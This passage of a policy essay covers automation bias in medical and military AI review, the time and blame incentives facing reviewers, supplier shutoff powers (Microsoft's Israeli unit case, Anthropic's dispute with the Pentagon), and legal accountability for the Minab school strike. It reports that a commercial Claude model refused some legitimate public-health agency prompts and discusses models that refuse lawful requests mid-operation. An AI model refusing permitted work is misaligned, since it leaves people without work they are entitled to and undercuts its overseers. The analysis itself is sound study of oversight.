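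*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias among doctors seeing real patients. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who hadn't seen the assessments. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show how often the doctors would have caught one.

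### Advice that comes with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. Their program, CORA, uses a language model to answer dermatology questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

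Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on its citations:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| The physician was wrong and CORA was right: how often the physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician was right and CORA was wrong: how often the physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

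A careful reviewer should check the sources, and doing so usually helped. But when a wrong answer came with a plausible source, most physicians gave up their own correct answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

The physicians also lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice, which they did 61 times. They rejected CORA's wrong advice 31 times. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer would have been more accurate than the physicians who used their judgement.

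### People who reject good advice

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar loss with an older model, GPT-4. They gave half of 50 doctors access to it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these doctors scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a 2026 trial summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. They did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

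These results are a serious objection to relying on human review, because overrides help only if reviewers are right more often than the software when the two disagree. Like the KATE triage study, though, these trials used written cases, so reviewers lost the advantage of seeing the patient.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, had 1,411 participants who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group decided alone. A second group received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender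 and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them what each did. Even when the software's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so they were too sceptical of it in general. They still did not allow enough for its bias. People who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI discriminated against them. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

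Rejecting a system's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. They repeated a test that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 adults in nine countries for a 2024 study. In that study, people who knew a little about AI over-relied on it more than people who knew a lot.

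In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which could be right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

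Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was correct, and civilians did so in 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

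Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are doubtful because Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, yet their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Some of the apparent rejections may have come from people who were right the first time and had no reason to change their answer.

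The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers at their desks, and the researchers had surveyed the civilians three years earlier. An officer who is tired after several nights of a campaign might do worse. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made that kind of error before Minab.

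### The time budget

Even a very sceptical reviewer needs time to check. The average time available is:

review time per item = reviewers × minutes each has available ÷ items

If one officer had to approve the 1,000 targets from the first 24 hours of the Iran war during a 12-hour shift, they would have about 43 seconds for each. That time covers only the final check, because staff had prepared many of the targets earlier.

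The pace later slowed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, gives a total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of reviewers is not public, so the 20 analysts in this table are an assumption:

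| Situation | Calculation | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift | 1 × 720 ÷ 1,000 | 43 seconds |
| 20 analysts share the same work | 20 × 720 ÷ 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 20 analysts start five days ahead | 20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| 20 analysts review 400 new targets a day | 20 × 720 ÷ 400 | 36 minutes |

If three analysts must check each target independently, each has a third of the time. Analysts can also sensibly approve the obvious targets quickly and spend hours on the doubtful ones, which the averages don't show. That works only if something marks the doubtful ones, and the school at Minab apparently did not look doubtful to most of the people who handled it.

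Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). But Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets from the Lavender system was probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

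The same formula gives the number of reviewers an organisation needs. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to open a recent image of a fixed site and check it for signs of civilians, 1,000 sites take 30,000 minutes, or about 42 analysts for one 12-hour shift. A large military can supply that many, especially before a war whose start date it chooses. But more analysts would not give the approving officer more time, so that officer would have to delegate some approvals or accept fewer targets.

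It also matters when the reviewer gets the time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, cites experiments in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. Having enough time after seeing it made them less likely to follow it blindly. But the planted errors still misled many of the doctors in Pakistan, even though they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no other patients to see.

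### When following the software is safer for the reviewer

A reviewer who suspects an error may still let it stand, because overriding can be worse for them personally. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, B1 the blame for overriding a correct output, and B2 the blame for following a wrong one. The expected blame is (1 − *p*) × B1 for overriding and *p* × B2 for following. A reviewer who wants only to avoid blame therefore overrides when:

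*p* > B1 ÷ (B1 + B2)

The threshold that minimises harm has the same form, with the harm from each mistake in place of the blame. The two thresholds match only if blame is proportional to harm.

In the emergency-room case, where software gave a head scan a low priority, suppose that following a wrong score does 9 units of harm and overriding a correct one does 1. The doctor should override whenever *p*, the probability that the score is wrong, is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. But suppose the hospital treats unnecessary overrides as delays, so the blame for one (B1) is 3, while the blame for following a wrong score (B2) is only 2 because the doctor can point to the score. A doctor trying to avoid blame would then override only when *p* is above 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%.

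Between 10% and 60%, the doctor's interest conflicts with the patient's. At 30%, for example:

| | Follow the score | Override it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Expected blame for the doctor | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |

The doctor follows the score, and the expected harm is almost four times what it would be with an override.

Paperwork raises the threshold further. If every override burdens the doctor by an amount *c*, whether or not it was right, the threshold becomes (B1 + *c*) ÷ (B1 + B2). With *c* at 1, the doctor in this example needs to be more than 80% sure. With *c* at 2, the threshold reaches 100%, and a self-protecting doctor never overrides.

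People also expect less blame for following a wrong recommendation (B2) when mistakes stay hidden. Patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of denied admissions to nursing facilities. If an insurer's reviewer faces blame for a wrong denial only after an appeal, a B2 of 2 falls to an average of 0.36. With the blame for overruling a correct recommendation (B1) at 3, a reviewer trying to avoid blame would then overrule the system only when at least about 89% sure it was wrong.

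All of these values are invented, and real people also care about their patients. Adam Hart refused to give the fluids even though he had been told to. But Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. Accepting a default score probably feels like inaction, whereas approving a missile strike does not, so the same tendency might make an officer more cautious.

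Automation bias makes the problem worse by lowering the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. If that chance is 70% but a doctor believes it is 30%, the doctor will follow the software even though the true figure is above the 60% threshold for overruling it.

People should sometimes be very sure before overruling a system, but fear of blame can make them want more certainty than the possible harm justifies. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To override the tool, the specialist must document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool proves correct. Following the tool when it is wrong may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the specialist should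 be at least 80% sure the nodule is harmless before overriding the tool. But if a missed cancer also brings 19 times as much blame, a specialist who wants to avoid blame will want to be 95% sure, and more patients will have biopsies they don't need.

### Whether clinicians can supervise AI while treating patients

Drawing on the thyroid case, Toro-Tobon argues in the BMJ that clinician review of AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on as a failsafe. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend such review, which assumes that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. Many clinicians already have no time or attention to spare, and they often can't see how a tool reached its output. They must also work out whether that output fits the particular patient.

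People may not have time to check a system's outputs. If a clinician receives 40 outputs in a shift and a real check takes three minutes, checking them all takes two hours. The clinician must take that time from patients or skip most of the checks. Alerts that are usually false make this worse. At Michigan, staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Hospitals might be able to fix these problems by improving design, training and staffing. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, with mixed results.

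Training alone is the least convincing remedy, since the 20-hour course did not prevent errors among the doctors in Pakistan. It may have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. West Point's cadets also receive AI training and did better than civilians, but they differ from civilians in many other ways.

Warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the six cases again came with planted errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its advice on each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the warnings, though the true effect could plausibly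 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method should work best when the models make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, the light will be green and the doctor will have another reason to trust a wrong answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help doctors catch an AI system's errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology and found that an explanation of the model's reasoning could help doctors catch its errors. Whether an explanation helps may depend on its format and on whether the doctor can check it against the image. Physicians could check CORA's citations, but the citations still misled them when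 a source seemed to fit.

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that users find such systems less useful, so staff on a busy ward might resist them. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians always answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they still gave up correct answers.

The trials provide the least evidence about workload, because the doctors in them had only a few cases and no ward to run. Lighter workloads would probably help, since people can't catch errors in output they have no time to read. But doctors still missed errors in the trials, where conditions resembled a very light workload. This supports Toro-Tobon's conclusion that a clinician's review shouldn't be the only safeguard, although it doesn't show that the review is useless.

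Better software won't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who sees one error in a thousand outputs has little reason to expect the next one. One possible remedy is to plant known errors among real outputs and measure how many reviewers catch, as long as someone removes the planted errors before they can affect a patient or a target.

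Military users could ask suppliers for software that helps them question a recommendation. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he thinks AI that copies existing military tasks could lead to the same error faster.

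## When the supplier can switch the system off

Staff who use a system may lack the time or incentive to stop it, but its supplier may be able to do so without the consent of a commander or hospital manager. How much control the supplier has depends mostly on where the software runs.

### How a supplier can stop its software

Most suppliers start with terms of use, in which the customer promises not to use the software for certain purposes. If the customer breaks that promise, the supplier has grounds to end the contract, but the terms themselves don't prevent the prohibited use.

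An AI company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works like an override that someone chose months earlier, without seeing the specific request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the government to give the agency suitable access.

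A supplier that hosts the software can also filter requests as they arrive, or cut off the customer's access. Any supplier can withhold updates, which leaves the customer with a version that gradually becomes outdated.

| Supplier's means | On the supplier's cloud | On the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The supplier can enforce them by ending access | The supplier can sue, but can't block the use |
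| Trained refusals | They work | They still work, unless the customer can retrain the model |
| Live filters | They can block a request | They work only if the customer keeps them running |
| Ending access | It takes effect at once | It has no effect, unless the software needs the supplier's permission to run |
| Withholding updates | The customer stays on an old version, if the supplier still runs it | The old version keeps working |

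Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, is close to the last column, even though some of it runs on other companies' clouds. According to the court, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Poland wants similar independence from Palantir. On 27 November 2026 it agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for the Maven Smart System, and its defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the company, points out that this arrangement doesn't settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the contract early. Palantir may be unable to switch off a server it can't reach, but without Palantir's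 updates Poland could have a targeting system that nobody maintains.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft ran its services on its own cloud, so it could cut off a military customer directly. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian investigated jointly with +972 and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Microsoft's staff were already pressing it over its role in the war, and a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, according to The New Arab.

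Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft relied on a standard term of service that prohibits mass surveillance of civilians to disable specified subscriptions, which covered some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Smith did not announce an end to its other business with the defence ministry.

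Microsoft made the decision seven weeks after the article, by which time the recordings were probably gone. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of publication and reportedly planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft therefore withdrew its own services but may not have stopped the surveillance.

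A cloud supplier can have complete power to cut off a customer and still not know when to use it. Microsoft acted only because outsiders had told it what was happening. It does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers worked from the company's own financial records, documents and emails. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

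### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed many uses, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon apparently did not see these limits as a danger at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

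In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but sought to keep two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

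The Pentagon refused. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. Otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

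Amodei declined on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth made it formal on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

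Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
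| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | Yes, because the law does not require a bad motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism, which violated free speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, because nothing was urgent | Acceptable, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |

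The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a risk because they were applying different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law. But the wording of the laws can't explain why the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the 2-1 majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it, because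 the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

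### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

In March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic trains each new model and could add restrictions to it that the Pentagon doesn't want or doesn't know about. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the appeals hearing in May.

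Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The Pentagon and its contractors test every new model and decide when to install it, so they should find any unwelcome restriction before anyone relies on the model. Anthropic's lawyer added that the Pentagon could stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

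The appeals court majority replied that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". If the Pentagon needs each new version to keep up with its rivals, it depends on whoever trains the models. This is a fair point, and testing doesn't fully answer it. Tests can show that a model performs ordinary military tasks, but they can't cover every situation in which it might refuse.

However, the same is true of any supplier's opaque model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, but said it distrusted Anthropic in particular. Part of its evidence was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to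 it. Other suppliers have a reason not to ask how their models are used if asking can count against them.

The ruling could also discourage other kinds of shutoff. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now label a software company a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or because it can send updates. By that reasoning, the power Microsoft used in 2025 would also be grounds for the label. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

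So far the Pentagon has not treated every supplier that way. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that such limits are unacceptable in themselves, although the two companies' contracts may differ in their terms and in who interprets them.

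### For and against a supplier's veto

The best argument for a veto is that suppliers know things about their models that customers don't. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In tests, the supplier may have seen a rare failure that a commander might learn about only when it happens.

A supplier may also find it easier to say that a system isn't ready because it is further from the mission. Unlike the commanders before Minab, it doesn't have to approve targets by a set date. But it does face commercial pressure. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and few companies would accept that over a contract term.

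The supplier's distance from the decision also leaves it without information about the case. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, so it couldn't recognise a mistaken target. It could judge much better whether a model is fit for a type of task than whether to stop a particular strike.

Neither voters nor Congress chose the Anthropic executives who hold this power, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, and not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could decline to supply a product for uses it considered unsafe. That distinction is reasonable when a customer can easily go elsewhere, but weaker when only a few companies make the most capable models, because their refusals can then limit what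 an elected government can do.

A stop in the middle of an operation could also kill people. If a model that helps to track incoming missiles refuses a request, its users may have seconds to find another way. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that account is right, it was a poor arrangement, because a commander can't wait for a company to answer.

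These objections are strongest when a supplier intervenes during an operation, and much weaker when both sides have agreed and tested limits beforehand. Brokers already set limits on their clients' orders in advance. A military contract could likewise list prohibited uses, require the supplier to disclose everything the system is trained to refuse, and set a notice period for withdrawal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have reduced the risk of a sudden gap in service.

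### What a ban on autonomous weapons leaves out

Even a perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The legal researcher Rosa Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that Anthropic's position treats human authorisation as the main safeguard when it may be only nominal. In her account, operators can judge a target when software only displays information, but not when it combines data into a finished target profile, because they never see the context that gave the data meaning. The law of war requires that judgement, for example when deciding whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment.

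Under Anthropic's terms, a commander could apparently use Claude to help draw up a list of a thousand targets, as long as people approved the strikes. That condition would not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because people approved it at every stage.

Villar perhaps goes too far in suggesting that approving a machine-made profile can't involve real judgement. An analyst with half an hour and a recent satellite image could check one properly, but a ban on full autonomy doesn't guarantee analysts that much time. A supplier could ask for a contract that requires a minimum review time or a second source of evidence on every target. If it can't see how the customer uses the software, though, it would have to rely on the customer's records or an independent auditor to check compliance.

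The ban still keeps a person in a position to refuse, which matters if an organisation later gives that person more time and information.

### Control without liability in medicine

Hospitals can face the reverse of the Pentagon's complaint when a supplier keeps control of the software but disclaims responsibility for the results. In a 2009 article in the medical journal JAMA, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts for hospital software that protected suppliers from liability for errors, even when clinicians had followed the supplier's instructions. The suppliers reasoned that clinicians, as trained professionals, should catch mistakes. After Minab, Palantir similarly said that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its job.

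Suppose a hospital rents a sepsis alert that runs on the supplier's servers. The contract makes clinicians responsible for checking every alert and lets the supplier update the model at any time. After one update, the model starts to miss infections in patients who have recently had surgery. The hospital can switch the alert off, as Michigan did, but it can't go back to the previous version, and it may not know that the model has changed.

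An operating manual can't transfer responsibility to the user if the manufacturer can change the machine afterwards, though Matthias thought it could for ordinary machines. The contract also relies on clinicians to catch errors, but many in the trials failed to do so. Such a clause may decide whether the hospital or the supplier pays, but an injured patient never signed it and may still have a product liability claim.

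The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude Gov was better in this respect, because the Pentagon could test each version and choose when to install it. A hospital could ask for advance notice of updates, a trial on its own patients' records and the right to keep the old version for a time. It could also ask the supplier to accept liability for errors that an update introduces. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to run the tests. It would probably need a regulator or a group of hospitals to test updates for it.

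## Who answers after the harm

A contract can settle who pays when a hospital and its supplier disagree, but it doesn't determine what a prosecutor, a regulator or a patient has to prove. A war crimes prosecutor usually has to show what a particular person knew or intended. A financial regulator can penalise a firm for inadequate controls, whatever anyone intended. A patient has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective.

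### War crimes and the Minab school

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that an attack can break the law of war without being a war crime. To establish a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the treaty, so the court currently has no jurisdiction over Minab, but lawyers often use the treaty's definitions to analyse conflicts outside the court's jurisdiction.

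The people who planned the Minab strike meant to hit the building but apparently did not know it was a school. In March, Just Security concluded that this kind of mistake falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, even if gross negligence caused it. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) likewise concluded that the strike could be the crime of attacking civilians only if the attackers had the required intent and knowledge.

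Others think recklessness could be enough. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason, whereas a negligent person may never have thought about the risk. Kumar (2026) argued in April, in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, that a reckless strike might still be criminal. The UN fact-finding mission went further in September, finding that the US had attacked the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, according to The Times of Israel's *US strike that hit Iran school was ‘indiscriminate,’ likely a war crime*.

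Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports two of the mission's arguments: that repeated hits showed US forces had aimed at the school, and that Trump and Hegseth had dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. Planners who believed the building was a barracks would have aimed at it just as carefully, so the repeated hits don't show that they knew it was a school. The dismissal of those practices is evidence of an attitude at the top of the government, but it doesn't show what the officers who approved this target believed.

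Lawyers also disagree about which standard of intent applies. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute as requiring the accused to have been nearly certain of the result. One court could therefore convict an officer whom another would acquit on the same facts.

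Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, takes a position between these in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She accepts that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but says that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue the attackers had not at least accepted the risk. Bloomberg later reported that investigators found people throughout the process were confident the site was still military. This weakens Bo's inference, because people can carelessly miss an obvious risk without accepting it.

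### What the bypassed warnings change

Reports in July that commanders had bypassed alerts strengthen the argument for recklessness, because anyone who dismissed an alert knew the record needed checking. Aydogan quotes one of CNN's sources as saying, "It was obviously old info." But most old records of fixed military sites are probably still accurate, so dismissing an alert doesn't prove that a commander knew of a substantial risk.

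Suppose that commanders approved 300 targets with unresolved alerts, and that 1% of such records conceal a building that has become civilian. Both numbers are invented. The risk for any one target is 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 300 is civilian is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A commander who approved the whole list would almost certainly hit a civilian building, but would have no strong reason to suspect that any particular target was one. War crimes trials normally examine one attack at a time, so they are poorly suited to judging a decision about a list. The problem is more acute with Lavender, because the Israeli army reportedly knew that about 10% of the names in its sample were wrong.

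Command responsibility can make commanders liable for crimes by their forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes or were about to. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. In either case, they must also have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. Just Security applied the civilian test to the commanders at Minab, which made a prosecution look harder than it would be.

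Its conclusion probably still holds. A commander can be liable only if someone under their control committed a crime. If the analysts, planners and launch crew all made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, regardless of the alerts.

Just Security acknowledged that there might be evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. The published reports, including Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, describe only alerts about the age of the records. A prosecutor can't convict a commander by combining the 2019 analyst's knowledge of the site with the commander's authority.

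The alerts matter most for dereliction of duty, which Just Security considered the more realistic charge. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the accused meant to hit a school. If the failure caused a death, the maximum sentence is 18 months for negligence and two years for a wilful failure. In March the most likely defendant seemed to be whoever had failed to update the record, but the alerts point to the senior officers who approved the targets.

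Those officers might have a defence if no rule required them to resolve an alert before approving a target. The charge also applies only to people in uniform, so it can't be brought against the civilian leaders who demanded an overwhelming first assault.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty, and it owes full reparation if they break the law of war. It makes no difference that one part of the military knew about the school and another approved the strike. Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* argues that the families should receive compensation and rehabilitation.

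| Legal route | What someone must prove | Who could answer | Who could bring the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Intent and knowledge, or recklessness on the UN mission's view | People who planned or approved the strike | US prosecutors, or the ICC if Iran accepted its jurisdiction |
| Command responsibility | A crime by subordinates that the superior should have prevented or punished | Military or civilian superiors | The ICC, on the same condition |
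| Dereliction of duty | A duty and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it | Members of the US armed forces | The US military |
| State responsibility | US forces broke the law of war | The United States | Iran, if a court had jurisdiction |

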